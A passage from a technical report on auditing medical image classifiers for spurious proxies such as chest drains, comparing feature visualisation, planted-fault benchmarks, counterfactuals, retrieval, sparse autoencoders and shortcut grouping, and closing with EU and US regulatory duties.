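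In a separate test, the researchers gave 16 saliency methods photographs that already contained a patch and measured how well their maps matched the patch's location. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

### Fourier images compared with pasted patches

The Fourier and CPPN images of the class logit had success rates of 12% and 37%, although both came from the same network and the same code library, Lucent. The poor result for the Fourier images therefore does not apply to feature visualisation in general. An audit that starts with the Fourier parameterisation should also include a CPPN run. A CPPN computes colour as a fairly smooth function of position, so it is better suited to tubes and markers than to scanner grain.

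The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to feature visualisation. Casper and colleagues tuned TABOR's settings for ImageNet but mention no such tuning for the Lucent methods. The off-the-shelf code sometimes failed to produce an image for an internal unit, and participants then saw a plain grey square. Some of the low scores for these units therefore reflect software failures.

The patch methods have a different objective. If x is a photograph, P is the patch and t is a random transformation, they search for

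P∗ = argmax E[ f( paste(x, t(P)) ) ]

where f is the network's score for the wrong class and E is the average over photographs, transformations and positions. In ordinary feature visualisation the search controls the whole image, but here it controls only the patch and has to raise the score in a scene with other content. This is closer to the auditor's question, which is whether adding a drain to a patient's X-ray changes the diagnosis.

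The patch methods also received help that an auditor would not have. For the four faults that work only in one class of photograph, the researchers pasted the patches into photographs of that class. This help doesn't explain why the best patch method did better than the CPPN images, because the two had nearly the same success rate on those four faults (20% and 19%). The difference came almost entirely from the eight faults that work in any photograph, where the rates were 61% and 47%.

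The low rates for the class-specific faults matter because medical proxies can also depend on context. For example, a classifier might use a metal token only in X-rays taken at the bedside. To reveal this, an image optimised from random noise would have to show both the token and the signs of a bedside X-ray, and a viewer would have to realise that the two are connected.

The generator may explain the high success rates for natural objects, since it can produce a recognisable sandwich more easily than an optimiser working on pixels can. An audit would need a generator trained on X-rays, which could itself hide or add drains. SNAFUE avoids generated images in its final step, but it can find only what is in its collection, and it sometimes misses that too. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE ranked the actual trigger among its top 10 for only two.

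### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used the same faulty network. The first task was to make images or captions that helped people identify the 12 known faults more than 49% of the time, the previous best result. The second was to name the triggers of four secret faults by any method.

An entry by Yun and colleagues beat the earlier record on the first task. It retrained a generator to draw patches that caused the wrong prediction without resembling the wrong class. Across the benchmark and the competition, various methods helped people identify all the patches and natural objects, but the styles were still hard to identify.

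The second task was closer to an audit because contestants had to name each trigger without a list of options. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The entries from Yun and colleagues and from Nicolson each identified all four, two other entries each identified three, and an entry that used SNAFUE identified one. The five entries got 15 of 20 guesses right.

This success rate is probably much higher than an auditor could expect. The contestants knew that the network had four secret faults, which classes they affected, and that each trigger was a natural object. Both entries that found all four triggers also compared the faulty network with one that had no planted faults. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of words and kept the words to which only the faulty network was unusually sensitive. A medical auditor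 rarely has a version of the classifier known to be free of proxies.

Tagade and Rumbelow entered a version of their prototype method and identified the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but guessed a Christmas tree for the potted plant. In their account, which Casper and colleagues include, maximising the class logit tended to obscure subtler features, such as the planted triggers, in favour of stronger features learned in ordinary training. They therefore replaced the logit with a cosine similarity objective and used a diversity term to reward differences between the images, but strong natural features still tended to dominate. They concluded that larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity term were probably necessary, which could make the method hard to use for finding such faults at scale.

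This is direct evidence that the strongest image can omit a feature the network uses, as in the invented example where a drain hides a metal token.

### Predicting a network's response

Other studies have tested whether optimised images help people predict how a network will respond to photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that activated it least. These were either real photographs or images optimised by the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's response, and chose the one they thought activated it more strongly.

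In Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 study, participants saw two copies of a new photograph, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a different place, and had to predict which copy still activated the channel strongly. This is harder because they must identify which part of the photograph activates the channel. The table shows the results of both studies.

| Task | Participants | Optimised images | Natural photographs | No reference images |
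|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, experiment 1 | 10 | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Choose between two photographs, experiment 2 | 23 | 72% | 91% | – |
| Choose between two covered copies | 323 crowdworkers | 67% | 66% to 67% | 60% |

The natural photographs in the last row include two variations: a mixture with optimised images, and photographs with everything blurred except one patch.

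In the first task, participants were also faster and more confident with natural photographs. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it, and carefully selecting channels that looked easy to interpret made little difference. When participants saw only one reference image, their accuracy fell to about 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph.

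In the covered-image task, optimised images improved accuracy by only seven percentage points over no images. A participant who always chose the copy in which the main object was still visible would have scored 63%. The two researchers who designed the experiment also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers, so inattention or inexperience is unlikely to explain the small benefit.

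Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the easier task with nine networks, 767 internal units and more than 1,900 participants. Participants were about 80% accurate with natural photographs, which helped them more than optimised images did for every network. The newest designs, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, were harder to interpret than the oldest, GoogLeNet (another name for Inception-V1). Optimised images were substantially more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes than for an ordinary one, but natural photographs were still better. Performance fell sharply on a harder version of the task.

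Despite these results, an auditor should look at optimised images as well as the X-rays that score highest for pneumothorax. In the matched archive, real X-rays can't show whether the classifier uses the lung or the drain. Real images also can't reveal a trigger that is absent from the collection, the case Casper and colleagues designed their benchmark to test. By contrast, the prediction studies used ordinary ImageNet photographs, which contain plenty of examples of most features that a channel responds to.

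These experiments also differ from an audit in that most of the tested units were internal channels, and participants had to predict the response to a whole or covered photograph. An auditor usually visualises the margin between two diagnoses and wants to identify one unexpected feature. Someone could notice a tube despite predicting activations poorly, or miss it and still predict them well by recognising a typical chest.

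### MACO's study with people

Fel and colleagues used the covered-image task to compare MACO, their method that fixes the strength of every wave, with the older Fourier method. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Participants saw MACO images with or without transparency, images from the older method, or no images. The targets were the outputs for 19 ImageNet classes, such as hot dog and broccoli, in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

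In a pilot study, people who saw no images were right 83% of the time. One of the covering squares was often on the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main study, the researchers changed the task so that this square covered either an object of another class or a different part of the same object.

The results are differences in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The last column converts each difference into an accuracy by assuming, for illustration only, that people who see no images are right 60% of the time.

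| Images | Difference in log-odds from no images | Accuracy if it is 60% without images |
|---|---|---|
| Older Fourier method | 0.26, not significant | 66% |
| MACO with transparency | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without transparency | 0.92 | 79% |

The figure for the older method is calculated from the published differences between the other conditions. It is about two standard errors above zero but not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study doesn't show that the older images are useless. Their estimated benefit is similar to the seven points that Zimmermann and colleagues measured in 2021.

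MACO's advantage over the older method was significant with and without transparency. Transparency, which is supposed to help viewers ignore irrelevant texture, made no significant difference. All participants judged all three networks, and their predictions were worst for the vision transformer.

This is the best evidence that people understand MACO's images more easily, and it concerns class outputs, which are closer to an auditor's target than internal channels are. But participants could succeed just by recognising the class. Someone who sees a hot dog in the optimised image will choose the copy in which the hot dog is still visible. An auditor looking for a proxy has to notice something other than the class. Neither the planted-fault benchmark nor the competition included MACO. The study also had no condition with natural photographs, so it can't show whether MACO's images help more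 than photographs do.

Excluding the people who scored below chance may have improved the results slightly. Some of them may have misunderstood the task and consistently chosen the wrong copy, but the images may have misled others, and an audit should count those people.

### From photographs to chest X-rays

The benchmark's success rates come from multiple-choice questions, so they include lucky guesses. If people who do not recognise the trigger guess evenly among the eight options, the share who recognise it is

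d = (r − 1/8) / (1 − 1/8)

where r is the share of correct answers. This gives about 28% for the CPPN images of the class logit, 40% for the best patch method and nothing for the Fourier images. These are rough figures, since people who saw the Fourier images did not guess evenly.

These rates can replace the invented detection rates in the earlier drain example, keeping its 30% starting chance of reliance and 5% false-alarm rate. Seeing no drain then lowers the probability of reliance to about 25% if the detection rate is 28%, and to about 21% if it is 40%. If the detection rate is near zero, seeing no drain gives no reassurance.

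Even the 5% in this calculation is a guess, because the benchmark didn't measure how often people report a fault that doesn't exist. Every question had a correct trigger among its options, and none offered "nothing recognisable" as an answer. Participants never judged images from a network without planted faults.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones because, as Casper and colleagues point out, networks tend to learn planted associations very strongly. For each natural object they planted, they relabelled about 1 in 1,500 of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images. About 870 photographs with a fork were therefore labelled "cicada", alongside about 1,300 photographs of real cicadas. Most of the relabelled photographs presumably contained no cicada, so the network could fit their labels only by using the fork or something that accompanied it. In the pneumothorax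 archive, by contrast, the classifier can fit the labels without using the drain.

A fault can be hard to find even when the network has learned a strong association. People rarely recognised the styles, which were among the most effective triggers, and most often recognised the natural objects, which were the least effective. Recognition seems to depend at least as much on whether people can name the feature as on what the network has learned. A chest drain or a letter is fairly easy to name, unlike a slight change in contrast or grain.

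A fork is easier to spot in an image meant to show a cicada than a drain is in an image meant to show a collapsed lung, because a drain looks normal there. Readers who do not know which class the image represents are less likely to dismiss the drain, but they also lack the medical context that would help them interpret a faint line.

All of these studies used photographs of everyday objects and animals, and most participants were members of the public. The "experts" in Borowski and colleagues' study were people who knew convolutional networks, not clinicians. The success rates do not directly apply to radiologists reading optimised X-rays, who might do better because they know the anatomy or worse because they discount familiar equipment.

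An auditor can get more relevant rates by planting faults in copies of the medical classifier. Some copies would learn to rely on a drain, a corner token or a scanner's grain, each linked to the label with varying strength. Others would get the same extra training without a planted proxy. Readers would describe the optimised images in their own words, without knowing which copy produced them. The detection rate is how often they name the planted proxy in faulty copies, and the false-alarm rate is how often they name a proxy in clean ones. This requires many copies. If readers find the proxy in 6 of 12 faulty copies, the 95% interval for the detection rate is still about 25% to 75%.

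## Corroborating a suspected proxy with other methods

Since readers often miss or misread what an optimised image contains, an auditor should check a suspected tube with a method that fails in a different way. Which method to use depends on what the auditor doubts:

- Does the tube matter in a particular patient's X-ray? *Feature accentuation* starts the search from that X-ray.
- Would the diagnosis change without the tube? A *generative counterfactual* edits the X-ray until the diagnosis flips.
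- Do real X-rays with tubes cause the same response? *Retrieval* looks for them in a collection.
- Did the readers name the shape correctly? *Prompt search* describes the classifier's preferred images in words.
- Does the network contain other proxies that no image has shown? A *sparse autoencoder* lists candidates.
- Which patients does the proxy affect, and where in the image is it? *Shortcut grouping* sorts X-rays by region.

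### Starting from a patient's X-ray

Feature accentuation adjusts the Fourier coefficients of a real image to raise a target score, while penalising departures from the original image's activations. At each step it applies 16 random crops, with added noise, to both the edited image and the original. It then uses a saliency map to make the edit transparent in regions that have little influence on the classifier.

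The result depends on the layer at which the procedure compares activations. In *Feature Accentuation*, a penalty on early layers worked best, while a penalty on the pixels produced faint patterns all over the image and a penalty on late layers produced distortions. The heat map also needs a common scale across many images, because scaling each map separately would make small effects look large in an image that has no large ones.

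The method is well suited to explaining individual errors. In one example, a classifier mistook a barber's shop for a truck, and accentuating the "truck" logit turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. An auditor could do the same with an image of a healthy chest that the classifier labels as pneumothorax. If raising the margin turns a monitoring lead into something like a drain, the classifier may be mistaking the lead for a drain.

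However, the amount of change is a poor guide to importance. An image that already shows the target feature fully may not change at all, because no small edit would raise the score further. An X-ray with a conspicuous drain could therefore stay the same even if the drain determines the diagnosis. A second run that lowers the margin is a sensible check, because it should make the drain fade. The penalty can also hide proxies, because some may appear only in images that differ more from the original.

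The evidence that accentuated images help people is weak. In an experiment, participants saw a photograph that activated an internal feature strongly but for unusual reasons, then chose which of two similar photographs also activated it. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with the photographs that activated the feature most, and 50.3% with no explanation. *Feature Accentuation* reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but the published standard errors are about 5 percentage points each. If those errors apply to the averages, the 2.5-point difference between accentuated images and photographs is about a third of its standard error.

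### Editing until the diagnosis flips

Unlike a saliency map, a counterfactual image shows a change that would have led to a different prediction. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) draws this contrast for medical images. The auditor chooses the edit in the paired tests described earlier, but here a search finds it, so nobody has to suspect drains beforehand.

Most methods solve some version of

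h∗ = argmin [ loss(f(G(h)), target) + λ · distance(G(h), x) ]

where x is the patient's X-ray, and G and h are a generator and its code, as before. The loss is small when the classifier gives the edited image the desired output, and the distance keeps the edit small. *Feature Accentuation* explains why earlier methods needed a generator or a specially trained classifier. With an ordinary classifier and a strict limit on the edit, the search tends to find changes too faint for people to see.

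*A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* describes a method in which the user sets the probability that the edited image should receive, so the target need not be a complete reversal. An auditor could request probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the same patient and note what disappears first.

DeGrave and colleagues, who had exposed the COVID-19 shortcuts, published the best-known audit of this kind in 2023. They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from lesions that resemble them. For each classifier, they generated versions of skin images that it scored as more or less malignant, and dermatologists described the differences. Dermatologists use some of these differences themselves, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion. Others were undesirable, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the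 photograph. Colour balance is the kind of diffuse cue that people rarely recognised in the planted-fault benchmark. Comparing two versions of the same lesion probably makes such a cue easier to notice.

A counterfactual can look realistic without being trustworthy. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated images from real ones. Even images this convincing can contain changes that the classifier ignores, because a generator tends to change features together if they occurred together in its training data.

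Suppose the generator, trained on the matched archive, removes the drain and the collapsed lung in a single edit. In the earlier example, Model A relied mainly on the drain and Model B mainly on the lung edge. The full edit lowers both scores from 1 to 0, so the auditor can't use it to distinguish the models. If the auditor copies only the drain region of the edit onto the original X-ray, Model A's score falls by 0.9 and Model B's by 0.1. Counterfactuals are therefore most useful for suggesting edits that the auditor then tests separately, with a control edit for each.

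### Finding real images that trigger the same response

Retrieval uses real photographs instead of generated images. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues used it to build Spurious ImageNet, a collection of photographs that contain a class's proxy but not the class itself.

They began by splitting each class logit into parts. A logit is a sum over the units of the last hidden layer, in which each unit contributes its activation multiplied by a weight. Write ψ(x) for the list of contributions from image x, and ψ̄ for its average over the training images of the class. Principal component analysis finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which these lists vary most. Relative to the average image, component l adds

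αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ · ⟨vₗ, ψ(x) − ψ̄⟩

to the logit. The brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and 1 is a list of ones. Suppose there are two units, whose contributions exceed the average by 3 and 1, and the directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). Then α₁ is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and α₂ is −0.2 × 1 = −0.2, and together they account for the whole excess of 4.

A person decided whether each component represented a proxy by looking at an optimised image, the five training images with the highest α, and heat maps. The optimised image for one component of the "koala" class showed prominent leaves. The team then chose 100 classes with one proxy each and searched OpenImages, a separate photograph collection. They considered only photographs that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the class, sorted them by α, and kept 75 per class. Two people had to agree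 that each photograph showed the proxy without the object, for example a bird feeder without a hummingbird.

The measure is an AUC for each class, averaged over the 100 classes. A class's AUC is the probability that a real photograph of the class receives a higher class probability than a photograph showing only the proxy. The ResNet50 that the team used to find the components, which was trained to resist small adversarial changes, averaged 0.630, so the proxy-only photograph scored higher about 37% of the time. A standard ResNet50 averaged 0.851, and the best ImageNet classifiers averaged just over 0.92. Even in strong models, some classes, such as "flagpole", could score as low as 0.5.

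Because the team selected photographs that already fooled classifiers, these figures don't measure how often proxies cause errors in ordinary photographs. In a small check that avoided this problem, the team gathered 10 photographs for each of three proxies without using any model, and the ResNet50 predicted the associated class for 21 of the 30. A correction called SpuFix, which subtracts the positive α of the proxy components from the logit, reduced this to 7. SpuFix needs no retraining, so an auditor can also use it to test whether a classifier relies on a proxy.

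For X-rays, retrieval could help find the rare patients with a drain and no pneumothorax. But principal component analysis captures only what varies within a class. If every pneumothorax X-ray in the archive contained an equally visible drain, the drain's contribution would be part of the average ψ̄, and no component would isolate it.

### Searching through text prompts

DiffExplainer, a method by Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimises the input to a text-to-image generator instead of the image:

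t∗ = argmax E[ f(G(t, z)) ]

Here t is a list of numbers that replaces a written prompt, z is random noise, and E is the average over z. Each step draws new noise so that the prompt works for more than one picture. The gradient passes from the classifier back through the generator to t. Adding fixed words to the prompt can narrow the search. For example, "the shape of" steers the search toward shapes that raise the score.

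For an older ImageNet classifier, the "bee" prompt drifted towards flowers and the images contained no bees. To automate the judgement, Pennisi and colleagues optimised prompts for the five most important internal features of a class and generated 10 images for each. Software then marked the pixels belonging to the named object. If the object covered too little of the image on average, they called the feature spurious.

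Pennisi and colleagues compared their results for 90 classes with Salient ImageNet, in which people had labelled the same features. Among animals and other living things, agreement exceeded 80% both for classes whose features were all spurious and for classes with no spurious features. For classes with a mixture, it was about 50%. They attribute this to poor human labels, but guessing would also give about 50%, because half of the features in those classes were spurious. The method has therefore not been shown to work in classes that combine real evidence with proxies, where an auditor most needs it.

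The main danger is that the generator's images can reflect its own associations instead of the classifier's. Pennisi and colleagues criticise an earlier generator for drawing only what its training data contained, so that it kept producing bees and hid the flowers. A text-to-image generator is also limited by its training data, although it has much more of it. Photographs of bees usually include flowers, so a prompt that means "bee" will often produce both, whether or not the classifier responds to flowers. An image of flowers without a bee is much better evidence of a proxy, because the classifier gave it a high score when the object was absent.

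The same reasoning applies to drains. If a generator was trained on X-rays and their reports, the word "pneumothorax" in a prompt may produce a drain because the two often appear together. A drain is therefore weak evidence of a proxy when it appears beside a collapsed lung, and stronger evidence beside a healthy one. The auditor can measure how often the generator adds drains by generating pneumothorax X-rays without the classifier. If 70% of these contain drains, finding drains in 70% of the optimised images is not evidence that the classifier relies on them. The search is also unstable, since some random starts produce unclear images.

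### Working from output probabilities alone

Gradients are often unavailable, particularly for a commercial product. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, describe a class using only the probabilities that a classifier returns. The loop has four steps:

1. A text-to-image generator draws the current prompt, which starts as "a picture of a random object".
2. The classifier returns the probability s of the target class. The program compares s with a moving average of earlier values and with a target value.
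3. One language model suggests changes to the prompt, and another rewrites it.
4. The program stores successful prompts, tests their individual words as prompts, and finally returns the five words with the highest scores.

If s is 0.004 after a moving average of 0.001, the program sends the language model a message that the prompt is improving but still needs work, since the target is 0.01. These messages replace the gradient. The search stops after 1,000 steps or once the classifier has predicted the class for 10 images in a row. At 15 seconds a step on two high-end processors, a full search takes about four hours per class.

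In a test on 30 ImageNet classes, the words matched the class name with a score of 0.64 for a ResNet50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer. Random words scored 0.03. CLIP-Dissect, which needs both the weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 and 0.27 respectively. However, matching the class name is an odd measure for an audit, because if a classifier relies on a proxy, the correct description is the proxy. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect a biased classifier rather than a failed search. For example, typing scenes activated the "space bar" class whether or not the key was visible.

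A second, more relevant test used a bird classifier that relies on backgrounds. The method returned "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers used these words to sort the training images and retrain the classifier, which raised accuracy in the worst group from 62.6% to 88.6%. Retraining with the true group labels gave 89.9%. The search for these words needed no images, but it started from the phrase "a picture of a bird", and the retraining did need images.

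UNBOX works poorly for cues that are hard to put into words. It failed on ImageNet's "howler monkey" class, where the classifier seems to depend on subtle textures among dense leaves. Scanner grain would probably cause the same failure. The published experiments used a general-purpose image generator, so an auditor would first have to confirm that it can draw a plausible chest X-ray. A product that reports only "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" would also provide too little information to guide the search.

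### Listing features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations z as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

z ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the activations, b is a constant, and most of the strengths aᵢ are zero. An auditor can often interpret dᵢ by looking at the images in which aᵢ is highest.

Fel and colleagues audited their drain-confounded X-ray classifier this way in 2026. Their dictionary had 12,288 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. They kept the 120 features that best separated the training X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 then scored each of the 120 from 0 to 10. It gave 24 features a score of at least 8 when asked about tubes, drains and lines, and 38 when asked more generally for cues that are not evidence of pneumothorax.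 The 38 included drains, heart-monitoring leads, text printed on the image and the edge of a black border.

Asking the general question is more valuable for an audit because it revealed cues that nobody had named. To check the list, the researchers used the selected features to define eight directions and penalised the classifier for relying on them. In several configurations, worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded the 56.0% achieved by the classifier trained on balanced data. The eight directions also contained nearly all of the direction that separates X-rays with drains from those without.

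The experiment used drain labels in two steps, although the language model never received any. The 600 X-rays that defined the directions were balanced by drain status, and the researchers chose the settings by accuracy in the worst group of a validation set. With only 25 test patients in each group, small differences from the balanced classifier mean little.

Finding a drain feature in the network does not prove that the diagnosis depends on drains. Here the final step was linear, so the auditor can calculate the dependence directly. Let w be the list of weights for the margin, z the patient's input to the final step, and v a drain direction of length 1. Removing that direction lowers the margin by ⟨w, v⟩ · ⟨z, v⟩. If these values are 2 and 1.5, the drain direction contributes 3 to that patient's margin. If ⟨w, v⟩ is 0, the network detects the drain, but the drain direction does not affect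 the margin.

### Grouping shortcuts by image region

A proxy may affect only some patients, and different proxies may affect different patients. Achara and colleagues look for groups of patients affected by the same proxy by comparing heat maps from three models: the audited model, a reference model that predicts the same disease but was trained on balanced data, and an attribute model that predicts a suspected attribute such as the patient's sex.

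For each image, the method divides the three heat maps into a grid and ranks the squares by importance. It then calculates how closely the audited model agrees with the attribute model after removing what the reference model explains. If r is the correlation between two models' ranks, and the subscripts u, v and w stand for the audited, attribute and reference models, the result is the partial correlation

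ρ = (r_uv − r_uw · r_vw) / √[ (1 − r_uw²)(1 − r_vw²) ]

Correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 give a ρ of about 0.50. A high ρ suggests that the audited model uses regions related to sex that the reference model does not need. The method splits ρ into contributions from individual squares and sorts the images into groups, usually eight, with similar maps.

Achara and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including one in which they had linked fluid around the lungs to recorded sex. For a ResNet50, the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups was 41 percentage points, compared with 12 for the reference model. The shortcut maps concentrated on the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, while the disease maps concentrated on the lungs. When the researchers ranked each new image by its group's error rate, the top 20% of images contained substantially more than 20% of the errors in every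 dataset.

Masking the suspected regions narrowed the gap between subgroups for the chest X-rays but widened it for birds and tissue samples. Achara and colleagues do not consider these tests conclusive, partly because masked images are unnatural inputs for the network. A bright square on the map can also mean that the region ranked unusually low in both models, so it does not always mark a region that both use.

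The method needs labels for the attribute and enough balanced data to train two more models. An auditor with that much data could measure the gap directly, then use the grouping to find where the cue is and which patients to inspect.

### Comparing access and failures

The table describes each method as published. Activations are available only to someone who can run the network's internal layers, which normally requires the weights.

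| Method | Access to the model | Images needed | Can it reveal a feature absent from those images? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature accentuation | Gradients and activations | One real image, plus a collection to scale the heat maps | Yes, but the penalty discourages it | Leaves a fully visible proxy unchanged, or adds something the classifier had not detected |
| Generative counterfactuals | Outputs, and usually gradients | Real images, plus training data for a generator | Only if the generator can draw it | Changes several features together |
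| Retrieval with components | Activations and last-layer weights | Training images of the class and a large collection | No | Misses proxies that are constant within the class or rare in the collection |
| DiffExplainer | Gradients | None, if a suitable generator exists | Only if the generator can draw it | Draws objects that the generator associates with the disease |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities | None, if a suitable generator exists | Only if words can describe it and the generator can draw it | Misses texture and other cues that are hard to name |
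| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, and last-layer weights to measure reliance | A varied set of images | No | Lists features that the classifier represents but does not use |
| Shortcut grouping | Saliency maps, which usually need weights | Images labelled for the disease and the attribute | No | Cannot look for an attribute that nobody has labelled |

Agreement between two methods adds little evidence if they share a weakness. DiffExplainer and UNBOX could both draw a drain because their generators associate drains with collapsed lungs. Retrieval and a sparse autoencoder could both miss a metal token because the archive they both use contains none. If the suspected proxy is a tube, it is better to combine a method that generates images with one that uses only real X-rays.

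### When feature visualisation and retrieval disagree

Suppose blinded readers report a tube in most of the images optimised for pneumothorax, under several priors. The auditor finds an internal direction that these images activate strongly and retrieves the 50 X-rays that activate it most from 5,000 taken at another hospital. Of those 50, 47 show heart-monitoring leads, 2 show a chest drain and 1 shows neither. The optimised images seem to point to drains and the real X-rays to leads. All the numbers in this example are invented.

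Before choosing between them, the auditor should count how often each object occurs in the collection. Suppose 1,000 of the X-rays show leads, 50 show a drain and none show both. Drains then appear in about 5% of the X-rays with either object, so even if drains and leads activated the direction equally, only about two of the top 50 would show a drain. The retrieval result is therefore compatible with a strong response to drains, and the two methods don't really conflict.

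A fairer comparison uses all 50 X-rays with a drain, 50 with leads and 50 with neither. If the direction responds about as strongly to drains as to leads, the readers' description remains plausible. If it responds no more to drains than to X-rays with neither, the readers probably mistook leads for a drain. In both cases, the comparison covers only an internal direction, so the auditor still has to test the margin. That test should be paired, adding a drain or leads to X-rays that have neither and comparing each edit with a control.

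| Effect of adding a drain | Effect of adding leads | What the auditor should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the margin | Raises the margin | The classifier responds to both, and retrieval showed few drains because they were rare |
| Raises the margin | None | The classifier responds to drains, and the leads activate a direction that matters little to the diagnosis |
| None | Raises the margin | The readers probably mistook leads for a drain |
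| None | None | Neither suspicion holds for these X-rays, provided that radiologists recognise the added objects |

Suppose that, compared with the control edits, a drain raises the margin by 1.9 (95% interval 1.6 to 2.2) and leads raise it by 0.7 (0.5 to 0.9). The auditor should then record that the classifier responds to both proxy features, and that drains have the larger effect per X-ray. Leads may still cause more false alarms at this hospital, because they are 20 times as common there. To find out, the auditor would have to count, for each object, the healthy patients who have it and whom the classifier labels as having a pneumothorax.

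## What the procedure can count for in a regulated approval

A regulator has to decide whether a device is safe and effective enough for its intended use. Knowing which features a classifier responds to can help identify risks that the developer should test, but it isn't enough to make that decision. Neither EU nor US law requires developers to use feature visualisation. Both require evidence about risk and performance, which an optimised image can't provide by itself.

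### EU duties and their dates

In the EU, a pneumothorax classifier is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The manufacturer has to manage risks and provide clinical evidence. Most diagnostic software also needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that national authorities designate to assess products. The regulation covers software of every kind and prescribes no technique for examining a neural network. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, is not binding, so it could recommend a technique but not require it.

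The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These systems include any classifier that is itself a medical device and needs a notified body's assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in medical devices and other regulated products because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also moved machinery to a list of products that the Act mostly leaves to sector rules, but it kept medical devices under the Act's direct requirements.

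| Duty in the AI Act | What the developer has to do | What optimised images could add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Suspected proxies for the list of risks |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases that could affect health | A reason to count how often a suspected proxy accompanies the disease |
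| Documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Describe how the system works and how the developer tested it | A record of the search and of the tests that followed |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable users to interpret outputs correctly and to override them | A warning in the instructions, if tests confirm a proxy |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level for the intended use | Nothing directly, because an image gives no error rate |

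The documentation duty is the most concrete. Under Annex IV (European Union, 2024), developers must describe their test data, metrics and any potentially discriminatory impacts, and include test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The list does not exclude an optimised image, but the image could only accompany a test report, not replace it.

The European Commission's *Annex 4* also lists the technical measures that help users interpret a system's outputs. Feature visualisation is a poor fit for this requirement because a doctor wants to know why the classifier flagged a particular X-ray, and an image optimised for "pneumothorax" is the same for every patient. Tagade and Rumbelow cite a "right to explanation" in EU law as one reason to develop interpretability methods. But they describe their own method as global, meaning it concerns what a model has learned overall,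 so it would not explain an individual decision either.

Article 9 doesn't prescribe how to identify risks, so a developer can use feature visualisation to do so. Article 9(10), reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, lets companies combine the Act's risk management with the procedures that other EU laws already require. A developer could therefore record a suspected drain proxy in the device's existing risk file.

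Looking for proxies related to ethnicity or health may require sensitive personal data. The 2026 amendment permits developers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must also restrict access to the data and delete them after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends. An auditor who plans to test a suspected proxy on real patients' records should first consider whether edited or synthetic X-rays would be enough.

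The duties could still change before 2028. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where medical-device law and other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that developers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. By 1 August 2027, it also has to publish guidelines on combining the two sets of procedures. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft when the amendment appeared, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The EU is also revising its medical-device rules, as Medtech Insight's *AI Act Is Officially Published* notes.

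Many classifiers will also be temporarily exempt from the new duties. If a developer lawfully sells one unit before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is less clear whether retraining a classifier on new X-rays counts as a significant change, although retraining can easily alter which proxies it uses.

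### US guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what developers should include in their applications. The FDA's website still marked it as a draft in July 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, and developers could use another approach that satisfies the law.

The draft has sections on risk assessment, data management, model development, validation and monitoring after release, and it includes an example model card (a short standard summary of a model). No section is devoted to feature visualisation. In the passage most relevant to an auditor, the agency encourages developers to contact it early if they plan to validate a device with novel methods, so a developer who wants to submit optimised images should ask beforehand how reviewers would treat them.

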